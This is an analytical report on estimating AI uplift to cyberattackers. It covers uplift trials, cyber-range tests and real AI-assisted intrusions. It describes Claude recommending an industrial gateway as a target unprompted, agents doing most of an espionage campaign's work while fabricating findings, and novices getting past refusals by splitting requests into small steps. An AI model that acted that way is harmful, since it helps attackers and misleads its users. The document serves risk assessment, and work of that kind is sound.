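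Finally, a computer drew values at random from the ranges each expert had given, multiplied them together and repeated this many times. The results form a spread of possible damage that reflects both the experts' uncertainty about their own estimates and their disagreements with each other.

#### What they found

With the best AI of late 2025, estimated damage was higher than without AI for seven of the nine kinds of attack, and it rose most for amateur phishing. None of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase across all nine, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. In their written reasons, the simulated experts mentioned the greater risk of detection and the lack of servers and other infrastructure for more attacks.

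The largest volume uplift was in amateur phishing and in data theft by small groups that buy stolen passwords. Attacks on electricity networks showed a hint of target uplift, because the number of attackers targeting large networks grew faster than the number targeting small ones. But successful attacks on large networks grew more slowly, so more attackers may have been trying without becoming much more successful.

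The calculation predicted that AI would reduce the number of attacks by the most capable espionage units. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of the time would hinder and sometimes mislead such skilled people. Small reductions in several quantities then multiplied into a larger one.

The other explanation is a flaw in how the language models expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attempts, the calculation uses this average:

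average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the most likely number of attacks without AI is 10, with a range of 2 to 60 and an average of 17. A simulated expert then estimates that with AI the most likely number is 11, with a range of 8 to 14 and an average of 11. The expert predicted a small increase, but the average falls by more than a third because the new range leaves out the high values. The predicted fall in espionage is therefore poor evidence that spies attack less when they have AI.

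The "current AI" results are also out of date. Murray and colleagues also modelled a case in which AI solves essentially all the test tasks, and the estimated damage was considerably higher. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as a measure because AI models already solved about 93 per cent of its tasks, though they reported far lower scores on BountyBench. The case with higher damage may therefore now be closer to reality than the "current AI" case, at least for the quantities that Murray and colleagues tied to Cybench.

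### How far expert estimates can carry the numbers

Human and simulated experts can be compared only in the ransomware calculation. Their estimates of the chance of success at each stage differed by less than 6 per cent on average. For quantities such as the number of gangs and attempts, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates. For the other eight kinds of attack, the estimates of these quantities come only from simulated experts, so they deserve the least confidence.

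The human experts had trouble too. One gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they ignored the starting figure. Another gave the same answer no matter how hard a task the AI could solve. The experts also disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the tasks got harder.

Measured success rates can replace some of the estimates. Anterola and colleagues multiplied borrowed estimates for each stage of a ransomware attack and got an overall chance of success of about 8 per cent. When they varied only the estimates for movement inside the network and removal of data, within plausible limits, the result ranged from 5 to 12 per cent. For their main calculation, they instead used results from AISI's 32-step cyber range, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in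 6 of 10.

Those results are real counts, but 2 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. The cyber range also gives the AI a fixed way in, so the result doesn't estimate the chance of breaking into a company. The 8 per cent figure is for a ransomware attack, while the cyber range tests network takeover, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure uplift.

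For a single case, the ratio between the chances of success with and without AI is usually easier to defend than an estimate of either chance. Any later stages that stay the same cancel out, so the assessor doesn't need to know how good the freight company's defences are. Suppose the AI raised the attacker's chance of adequate preparation from 50 per cent to between 70 and 95 per cent, and the better research either left the chance of a break-in after adequate preparation unchanged or raised it by half. Each attempt would then be between 1.4 and about 2.9 times as likely to succeed. Turning that ratio into a percentage requires a guess about the defences. If between 1 and 10 per cent of well-prepared attacks get through without AI, the attacker's chance of success without it would be between 0.5 and 5 per cent.

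## What experiments with people and tests of agents show

The estimate for the freight company's attacker depends on guesses about how well the same person would do with and without AI. Researchers can measure that difference in a human uplift study. They give people attack tasks on practice systems and let only some of them use an AI model. The others serve as the control group that a real case lacks.

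The comparison is fairest when participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the model. If they could choose, keen or skilled people might pick the AI group and do better even if the model were useless. With random assignment, any starting differences between the groups are due to chance, and these tend to shrink as the groups get larger. The researchers also set the baseline by deciding what the control group may use.

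### Which result the researchers count

Many of these studies use "capture the flag" challenges, in which participants attack a deliberately vulnerable system and prove they got in by finding a hidden piece of text, the flag. A long challenge has several stages, so researchers have to choose an endpoint, which is the result they count. This might be who finished the early stages, how many stages each person finished, or who finished the whole chain.

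The measured gain can depend heavily on where a study stops. For the invented beginner, it would be 40 percentage points in a study that stopped after preparation, but only 1.6 in a study of the whole attack. Readers should therefore compare a threat report about preparation with a study's early-stage results, and use whole-attack results for questions about successful attacks.

The early stages of a challenge match real preparation only roughly. They test the technical part, such as working out what a system runs and where it is weak, but participants don't have to choose a victim, research its staff, rent servers or avoid the police. Participants also know that a way in exists, because somebody put it there, whereas the freight company's attacker might have spent two weeks on a network with no usable weakness.

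### Meta's study in 2024

Meta, which develops the Llama models, ran an early study with 62 of its employees, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each participant spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, this time with Llama 3 405B as a chatbot.

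Success depended on scanning the network, identifying a weakness, exploiting it and gaining higher-level permissions. The first two phases are preparation, and the third is the break-in.

| Group | Phases completed with the model | Average time per phase |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 22% more | 9 min 12 s less |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s less |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced them. The model may have helped non-experts get further, but none of them finished all four phases in either hour.

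The order of the two hours makes even the 22 per cent hard to interpret. Everyone worked without the model first, so they could apply what they had learned in the second hour. If practice alone improved results by 15 per cent, the model added only about 6 per cent. But the second hour may also have been harder. Wan and colleagues mention that some sessions ran into people's scheduled meetings, and that volunteers hesitated to interrupt the model because they wanted complete answers for the observers. One answer in their published example took 37 seconds to generate. If tiredness and hurry cut performance by 10 per cent, the model added about 36 per cent.

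Wan and colleagues could have dealt with most of this by having a random half of the volunteers start with the model, so that practice and tiredness affected both conditions about equally. They warned that the design they used could detect only large effects.

Llama 3 also worked as an agent in 85 attempts to attack a Windows server. It found the server's open services efficiently, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. The people and the agent both did better at preparation than at the stages after it. Because the model dates from July 2024, these findings are now mainly useful as history and as a lesson in study design.

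### The RAND trial

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a much larger study from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. To measure how much AI helps attackers below expert level, the researchers recruited novices and people with more technical experience. Half of the participants had AI tools and half had none. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

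The participants worked on three end-to-end attack chains. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most of the estimated effects on chain completion were not statistically significant.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than an equal boost at every stage. This result bears most directly on the freight company's case. A beginner who would have given up on the first afternoon may keep going for two weeks because they can always get a next step from the model. That adds to the number of people who attempt an attack, even if each of them still usually fails.

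The trial also provides some evidence that AI saves time. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not statistically significant either. Comparing only the people who finished also loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because AI may change who finishes. If only the quickest novices finish without AI, but some slower ones also finish with it, the comparison would understate how much AI speeds people up.

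Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a query, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore tested models with their safeguards on. Its estimate of how much AI helps applies to an attacker with an ordinary account, but may be too low for someone using a downloadable model with the safeguards removed.

*Script Kiddie Uplift* (2026) suggests that refusals also depend on how people ask. In tests of ten models, requests that split an attack into small steps were rarely refused, even when the same models recognised the safety problem in a separate test. In an experiment with 38 novices and 101 attempts at eight tasks, people with code assistance got 0.88 steps further on average than people with only the internet (95 per cent interval 0.16 to 1.71), so some gain is likely but its size is very uncertain. Extra steps are a useful measure of progress, but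 someone can move from step two to step three and still fail to complete the attack.

#### Whether beginners gain more than experts

The 18 and 5 points in the RAND trial suggest that AI narrows the gap between beginners and skilled people, but data from a hacking contest suggest that it widens it. According to SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the hacking-challenge company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams over three days. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them.

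This was a competition, not a randomised trial, so the AI teams may have differed from the rest in other ways. It also tested agents, which a beginner may find harder to supervise than a chatbot. Talos found something similar in attackers' own files, where experienced users built much better tools. AI may help beginners most with getting started and experts most with finishing, but none of these studies is strong enough to establish that. An assessor who doesn't know an attacker's skill shouldn't assume that less skilled attackers get more out of the model.

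### Why an insignificant result is not a zero effect

The RAND trial found no statistically significant benefit from AI, but the headline "AI gives hackers no significant help" would mislead readers who take "significant" to mean "large". Statistical significance depends on how many people took part as well as on the size of the difference.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a trial has 40 novices in each group, and that 30 per cent succeed without AI and 48 per cent with it. Only the 18-point gap comes from RAND. The 95 per cent interval for the gain is:

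difference ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

= 0.18 ± 1.96 × √[(0.3 × 0.7)/40 + (0.48 × 0.52)/40]

= 0.18 ± 0.21

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, and n is the number of people in each group. The interval runs from about −3 to +39 points, which includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. But the interval also includes a gain of 30 points, which would double the success rate. Such a trial is decent evidence against a gain of 50 points, but very poor evidence that AI gives no gain.

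Researchers can work out beforehand how many people they need. A study's power is the chance that it will produce a significant result if the effect is real, and researchers often aim for 80 per cent. The number needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent standard of significance and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For a rise from 30 to 48 per cent, n is about 112. Smaller gains need far more people:

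| True change in success rate | People needed in each group for 80% power | Chance of detecting it with 40 in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 48% | About 112 | 39% |
| 30% to 40% | About 350 | 15% |
| 30% to 35% | About 1,370 | 7% |

With 40 people in each group, researchers would miss a real 18-point gain about six times out of ten. They would rarely detect a 5-point gain, even though it could mean many more victims if thousands of people are attempting attacks.

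*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance threshold for new causal claims, 0.5 per cent instead of 5. In the illustration, meeting it with the same power would take about 190 people per group. The paper also recommends giving more weight to the estimated size of an effect and the interval around it than to whether the result passes a cut-off. That seems right for judging whether AI helps attackers, because neither a provider nor a potential victim can wait for certainty before acting on a likely increase in risk.

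The 18-point gain should also be treated with caution. A trial with three chains and two levels of skill produces at least six comparisons. If AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 26 per cent. The largest of several noisy estimates is also likely to be too high, because chance helped to make it the largest. The claim that novices gained more than technical participants is even less certain, because with 40 people in each of four groups, the 13-point difference between gains of 18 and 5 points would have a margin of error of about 30 points either way.

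#### When everyone fails

On the harder RAND chains, if almost nobody in either group succeeds, the trial can't show much difference between them, however much the AI helped people along the way. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of completing a hard attack tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent. A group of 40 novices with AI would still contain no successes about two-thirds of the time, so the researchers would often see zero in both groups.

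Counting completed stages can show differences in how far people got, even if nobody finished. But researchers can't infer from an improvement in the early stages how many people would finish in a much larger group. To find that out, they would need easier chains, more people or more time. Real attackers often have more time than the eight hours RAND allowed.

### RAND's retest with agents

RAND soon got a quite different result when it gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and all the challenges together for less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts without any real cybersecurity knowledge, and mostly stepped in only when a process got stuck.

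| | RAND trial | RAND retest |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | People, half of them with AI | An AI agent, with light supervision |
| AI used | 2025 models as chatbots | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 as agents |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Control group | People without AI | None |

The difference between these results and the trial's doesn't measure how much uplift has grown, because three things changed at once. The tests replaced the chatbot with an agent that could run commands and react to the results, they used newer models, and the agent did the work that people had done in the trial. To find out which change mattered most, the researchers would also have to give people the newer models as chatbots and run the older models as agents.

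The retest didn't randomly assign novices to work with or without Claude Code, so it isn't a second uplift trial. Researchers who knew the challenges ran the agents, and they could recognise a stuck process more easily than a beginner might. Solving every challenge also doesn't give a success rate, because an agent can solve them all even if it needs several tries.

Even so, we can learn a good deal about uplift from the two studies together. The trial gives a baseline for the harder chains: almost nobody could complete them without AI. If an agent can complete them alone, the uplift depends mainly on how many novices could get the agent running. Suppose 60 per cent could, and the agent then succeeded 90 per cent of the time. Novices' success rate would rise from almost zero to 54 per cent. The 60 and 90 per cent figures are invented, but they would have to be very low for the uplift to be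 small. Sperisen and colleagues think that having to install Claude Code still puts off some non-technical people, but that this obstacle is shrinking because chatbots can help with installation.

So an assessor needs to know how the attacker used the model. The freight company's attacker asked for research and two programs in a chat and did the rest alone. That use is closer to the RAND trial. If the assessor had found in the account records that an agent ran the programs and corrected its own mistakes, the retest would be the better guide, and an estimate of the model's help based on novices with chatbots would probably be too low.

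### Cyber ranges

AISI tests longer attacks on its cyber ranges. *The Last Ones*, the 32-step range it used to compare open and closed models, simulates a small company network. A second range, *Cooling Tower*, has seven steps and simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment.

In April 2026, after the tests in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete *The Last Ones*. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10.

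| When AISI reported it | Model | Range | Attempts that completed the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | *The Last Ones* | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | *The Last Ones* | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | *Cooling Tower* | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | *The Last Ones* | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | *Zero Energy* | Every completed run |
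| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | *Zero Energy* | None |

Small numbers are a problem for tests of agents as well as people. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of three or more completions would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. Small numbers are also a problem for GPT-5.5, for which AISI gives 3 completions out of 10 and Anterola and colleagues used 2. The newer Mythos Preview also completed *Cooling Tower*, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence that it had improved.

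*Zero Energy*, the hardened network that the Astra models took over, is a more demanding test. It has separate areas for office work, administration and research, and automated protection on its machines. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to work out for themselves how to gain administrative control of the research area. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is well below the model's median and may be its quickest run.

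The models started *Zero Energy* without an account, so it looks more like a test of breaking in than AISI's earlier ranges, where the attacker already had access. But a mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines, so they skipped some of the work AISI had intended. "Every completed run" may not include every run AISI started, because it leaves out any that ended early for other reasons.

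#### What a network without defenders leaves out

*The Last Ones* had no defenders. *Zero Energy* had automatic protection but no security team, so nobody could respond to a suspicious event by cutting off the attacker. This matters because agents often make failed attempts, and each one may leave a trace that a security team could act on.

A rough calculation shows how much defenders could change the result. If each of 32 steps had a 5 per cent chance of alerting a team that immediately shut the attacker out, only 19 per cent of attacks would get through all 32 unnoticed. A model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time on an undefended network would then succeed about 12 per cent of the time. With a 1 per cent chance of an alert per step, it would succeed about 43 per cent of the time. No published range result gives the true chance of an alert, and a cautious agent might take fewer risks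 if there were signs of monitoring.

The ranges also lack the employees who open phishing emails, the forgotten machines and the old accounts that make real networks easier to attack. *Zero Energy* has no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on. A simulated network is therefore not always easier to attack than a real one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks *Zero Energy* may be more secure than many live company networks. He also warns that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

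A range without defenders could be fairly realistic for the freight company, which keeps thirty days of logs and may have nobody watching them at night. A bank with a round-the-clock security team has more reason to discount the results. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, although such tests are harder to build and their results will depend on how good the defenders are.

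### Tests that come out too high or too low

A model can do well on a test because it has seen the answers. Public hacking challenges have published solutions, and a developer may have accidentally included these in the model's training data. Researchers call this contamination. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best scores on Cybench, one of the task sets that Murray and colleagues used, rose from 10 per cent in early 2024 to 82 per cent in November 2025. Some older scores in that series have already been lowered to correct for contamination.

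Irregular also keeps private tasks that shouldn't appear in training data. On the hardest of these, models scored close to zero until mid-2025 and about 60 per cent a few months later. Memorised answers therefore can't explain most of the progress, though they may have raised some scores on Cybench.

During a test, Sperisen and colleagues saw one agent use progress that a different model had left on the target system, which saved the agent time and money. Leftover progress is a real danger to a company that cleans up only part of a break-in. In an experiment, though, it makes the second agent look better than it is, so researchers should reset the target before every attempt.

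In trials with people, contamination can also mean that members of the control group secretly use AI. This makes the uplift look too small, unlike contaminated training data, which make a model look too capable. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists secret AI use among the threats to a fair comparison, along with providers updating a model partway through the trial. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 30 to 48 per cent, but a quarter of the control group uses it. The control group's success rate becomes 34.5 per cent, and the measured gain falls from 18 to 13.5 percentage points.

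Tests can also underestimate a model if researchers give it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little computing power. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try more advanced ways of prompting Llama 3 as an agent, and that skilled attackers might have got more out of it. Irregular attributes part of the jump in performance on its hardest tasks to better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and keeps track of its work.

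An agent's test results also depend on its computing budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two older ranges. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing power by a given factor, performance improved by roughly the same amount, and they saw no plateau. For example, a model that completed 10 steps with a $10 budget might complete 13 with $100 and 16 with $1,000. A tester who stopped at $10 would underestimate how far the model could get for an attacker with more money.

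For these reasons, a clean success on an unfamiliar range is stronger evidence of what an agent can do than a failure is of what it can't, since an agent that fails might succeed with a better set-up. AISI calls its *Zero Energy* results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair for what the models can do on that network. But the results don't set a lower limit on an attacker's success against real companies, because the tests had no security team and AISI had switched off the safeguards that an ordinary user would face.

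### How quickly a finding of limited uplift expires

RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026 and the retest on 25 June. The retest describes AI as it was in April, so agents could already solve the trial's challenges before RAND published its finding that people with chatbots mostly failed them. The trial's participants had used some of the leading models of August 2025, and the fieldwork ended in January, so the trial was not badly out of date by the standards of academic research.

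Other findings became outdated just as quickly. At the end of 2025, Irregular wrote that models struggled to keep up the cycle of observing a network, forming a hypothesis and testing it. A year later, AISI described the Astra models doing this on *Zero Energy*. The second *International AI Safety Report*, from early 2026, concluded that AI "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences", as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. That April, Mythos Preview completed 32 steps in three of ten attempts. That may not count as reliable, so one could still defend the report's conclusion at that point, but it would be hard to apply to the Astra models on AISI's range.

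Test ranges also stop being useful for comparing new models once every new model completes them. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range *Zero Energy*, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

A reader should therefore date a finding by the models tested, not by its publication date. The RAND trial's finding of "limited uplift" applies to people below expert level who had eight hours to work and used 2025 chatbots with safeguards on. In December 2026, those models are at least sixteen months old.

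The finding is out of date even for attackers who don't have the newest closed model. If a provider bans an attacker, they can now download GLM-5.2, which is probably much more useful than the chatbots in the trial. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 roughly matches Opus 4.6, one of the models that solved RAND's challenges. It is weaker at long attacks, so it might not have solved all the challenges.

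The RAND control group can still serve as a baseline for similar tasks, because people without AI don't improve every few months. But the success rate with AI needs replacing. If a newer model can do a task that people failed with an older one, the old estimate of uplift is probably too low. If nobody has tested the newer model, the assessor should treat the old estimate as uncertain.

An old finding of large uplift can also become outdated. Companies can fix the weaknesses that made an attack easy, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may be helping defenders as well as attackers. Neither RAND study measured that help. A novice who could take over a company's unpatched system with Claude Code in April might fail in December if the company has installed its updates by then.

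## Three real cases worked through

A few published investigations of real attacks contain enough evidence to work through all the questions in order: who observed what, at which stage AI helped, what outcome is confirmed, and what the attacker could have done without AI.

All three cases include break-ins, unlike Google's case of the espionage group that only tried to build a framework. The baseline is still as hard to establish as it is for the freight company.

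### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, recovered many of the attacker's files in late February. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area, and Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help investigate that intrusion.

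Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run tools. They used OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and write it up in Spanish.

The attacker got into the utility's office IT network in January 2026 and had Claude survey it. Claude came across an industrial gateway, which passes data between the office network and the operational technology (OT), the systems that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the attacker had not asked Claude to look for OT. Claude still identified the gateway and recommended it as a priority target. Two rounds of automated login attempts failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data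 elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control system.

#### Success or failure

Whether the attack succeeded depends on which system counts as the target. The attacker broke into the office network but not the equipment that moves the water. If that equipment was the target, the attack failed, and everything the attacker did in the office network was preparation for a second break-in that never happened. The headlines "Hacker uses AI to breach water utility" and "AI-assisted attack on water system fails" would both be accurate.

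An assessor should choose the boundary before looking at the result, based on the harm in question. Someone responsible for the water supply needs to know about the OT, while someone responsible for customers' records needs to know about the office network. The idea of targeting OT came from Claude, and Dragos found that the attacker had no prior objective there, so it would be wrong to say that the attacker failed to achieve their aim.

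The evidence for the office break-in comes from the recovered files. SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the breaches Gambit reported. Those denials concern other organisations, so they cast more doubt on the size of the campaign than on the Monterrey case. The published totals also differ. Dragos's *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* reports 11 government organisations as well as the utility, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and* reports nine agencies.

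It is less clear how much AI helped with the break-in to the office network. Dragos' account of Claude's work at the utility begins after the attacker was inside. SC Media attributes the break-ins at the utility and several other victims to 20 flaws that Claude had identified. If that is right, AI also helped the attacker get in, but the published evidence is much more detailed about what Claude did afterwards.

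#### What the 350 artifacts show

The artifacts are good evidence that the attacker relied heavily on AI and used it at several stages. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, says reports of the wider activity show attackers using models to troubleshoot problems. Dragos describes a larger role for AI, calling Claude the "primary technical executor", and the many AI-written scripts support that description for Monterrey.

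But the number of files doesn't measure uplift. Claude kept revising its tools as the attacker reported what worked, so 350 files could be 50 programs in seven versions each. An attacker using ready-made tools might have done the same damage and left far fewer files.

#### Recognising the gateway

Claude recognized the gateway without being prompted, which is the best evidence that AI led to something the attacker would not have done alone. Dragos states on its report page that the attacker had no meaningful knowledge of OT and that the AI provided it. In its longer article, Dragos says only that the attacker did not demonstrate such knowledge. The more careful claim is easier to defend, because people don't necessarily tell a model everything they know.

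Even an attacker who knew nothing about OT could have looked up the product's name with a search engine. The uplift therefore depends on whether they would have noticed the gateway and bothered to look. The chance of getting from the office network into the OT is roughly:

P(OT break-in) = P(attacker notices the gateway) × P(entry once noticed)

Suppose, using invented figures, that Claude raised the attacker's chance of noticing the gateway from 20 to 90 per cent, and that an attacker who notices it gets in 5 per cent of the time. The overall chance of a break-in rises from 1 to 4.5 per cent. If the gateway's password is so strong that a break-in is practically impossible, the overall chance stays near zero with or without Claude. The failed logins don't cancel the uplift, since the attacker might have had better luck at another utility. However, Claude may have made this attacker worse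 off, because the attempts took time and could have alerted somebody.

Dragos is more concerned about other attackers. Far more of them know how to attack office IT than OT, and AI could direct many of them towards industrial equipment they would otherwise have ignored, which would be volume uplift. The Monterrey case shows that AI can direct attackers this way, but one case isn't enough to tell how often it happens.

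#### From days or weeks to hours

Dragos estimates that AI cut the time to build tools from days or weeks to hours. The time with AI can be checked against the recovered files. For example, the software for controlling compromised machines went from a basic version to a fully usable one within two days. Claude also wrote and kept improving a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for work inside the network.

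The estimate of "days or weeks" without AI is a judgement about how long such work would "traditionally" take. Nobody timed a similar attacker doing it by hand, and the estimate doesn't specify how skilled that attacker would be. It also seems to assume that they would write the same tools. Without Claude, they wouldn't necessarily write 17,000 lines, because the program used publicly available techniques, and free toolkits such as Metasploit provide some of the same functions.

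Suppose the work took four hours with AI. The speed-up depends on what the attacker would otherwise have done:

| What the attacker would have done without AI | Working time without AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted a free toolkit | 8 hours | 2 times |
| Written the tools in two days | 16 hours | 4 times |
| Written the tools in three weeks | 120 hours | 30 times |
| Given up | No finished tools | A new ability |

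These times are invented, but all four rows are consistent with the recovered files. Even the thirtyfold figure applies only to building tools. If tools take 36 per cent of an attack's resources, the average Rodriguez and colleagues found, an attacker who no longer had to use that share could make about 1.6 times as many attempts.

Speed matters more once the attacker is inside, because it leaves the defenders less time to react. Claude identified the gateway within hours of the attacker getting into the office network. If the utility's staff would have needed a day to notice the intrusion, an attacker who took a week to find the gateway might have been too late.

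#### No new industrial capability

Dragos found that the models gave the attacker no novel capability against industrial systems. Like OpenAI's similar findings, this doesn't rule out other forms of uplift. Dragos sells industrial security products, so its advice that companies need better monitoring of their operational technology (OT) suits its business. But a more frightening conclusion would presumably have been better for sales, which makes its finding of no novel capability more credible.

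#### A similar attack without AI

*The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) provides a comparison with hacking done without AI, which most cases lack. About a month before the AI-assisted campaign, a group called Chronus broke into Mexican government systems using what Maschmeyer calls traditional human hackers. They took more than 2,250 gigabytes of data, over 15 times the 150 gigabytes that Gambit reported for the AI-assisted campaign. People could therefore carry out break-ins of this kind without AI.

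The comparison is weaker evidence about labour. If Chronus had 20 members, an invented figure, they took about 113 gigabytes each, while one person with AI took 150. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes a single hacker, but Live Science describes a small group. If that group had four people, they took only about 38 gigabytes each. Gigabytes are also a crude measure, since a small file of passwords can be worth more than a large archive.

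Maschmeyer distinguishes efficiency, which is doing more with less, from effectiveness, which is getting in and achieving the aim more reliably. He thinks AI mostly improves efficiency and that unskilled groups gain the most. He also complained on 8 April that Gambit had not published technical details, but Gambit's technical report came out two days later.

In the Monterrey case, it is reasonable to conclude that AI saved the attacker time inside the office network and made an attempt on the operational technology more likely. The evidence is too weak to put a figure on either effect, and weaker still on whether the attacker would have got into the office network without AI.

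### GTG-1002

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it attributes with high confidence to the Chinese state. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes a system in which people chose the targets and Claude Code agents did most of the technical work. The agents took part in every stage from reconnaissance to stealing and sorting data. Anthropic could see only the work that passed through Claude.

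#### Targets attempted and targets entered

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means five, the group broke into about one in six of its targets.

Maschmeyer sees the many failures as evidence that automation isn't very effective. That may be right, but the comparison he needs is with the same group's results without AI:

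| Invented scenario | Targets attempted | Targets entered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Without AI, same number of targets | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Without AI, fewer but more carefully chosen | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Without AI, less skilled at the technical work | 30 | 2 | 7% |

If the second row is the right baseline, AI saved labour but produced no extra break-ins. In the third row, AI lowers the success rate but still produces two more victims, so someone counting break-ins and someone looking at the success rate would reach opposite conclusions. We can't tell from the published figures which row is right.

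The five successes are also a minimum. Anthropic could have missed a break-in that the group completed with other tools. It spent ten days banning accounts as it found them, which may have cut some attempts short, and an interrupted attempt is weak evidence of whether Claude could have completed the break-in.

#### Who did the work

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and patterns of the requests. Anthropic's web page about the campaign says people had to step in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each intrusion.

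An AI's share of the work can overstate its uplift. If people did 10 to 20 per cent of the work and would otherwise have had to do the rest themselves, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations with the AI. But an agent can make thousands of requests because each takes little effort, while a person might get the same result with far fewer. The AI would then have replaced less human labour than its share suggests.

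The figure also depends on how one measures work. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a flaw, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The human share of the time is about 3 per cent if both took their shortest times and 4 per cent if both took their longest. But the example leaves out the work people had to do first to build the attack system.

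#### The model's errors

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported obtaining passwords that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved.

If Claude reported 40 findings in an intrusion and an operator needed 15 minutes to check each one, the checking would take ten hours, even if most of the findings were real. Trying a bad password from a mistaken finding on a monitored system could also expose the intrusion. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it doesn't estimate how much they hindered this group.

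#### What the critics said

Maschmeyer reports that security researchers called Anthropic's account "odd", and possibly invented, because it contained no indicators of compromise (technical traces such as server addresses). Without them, outsiders could not check whether the group had attacked them or compare the campaign with others they knew about. Their absence is a good reason to be less confident in the details, but it isn't evidence that the campaign did not happen. Guru and colleagues later wrote that the campaign had confirmed victims, but they work for Anthropic.

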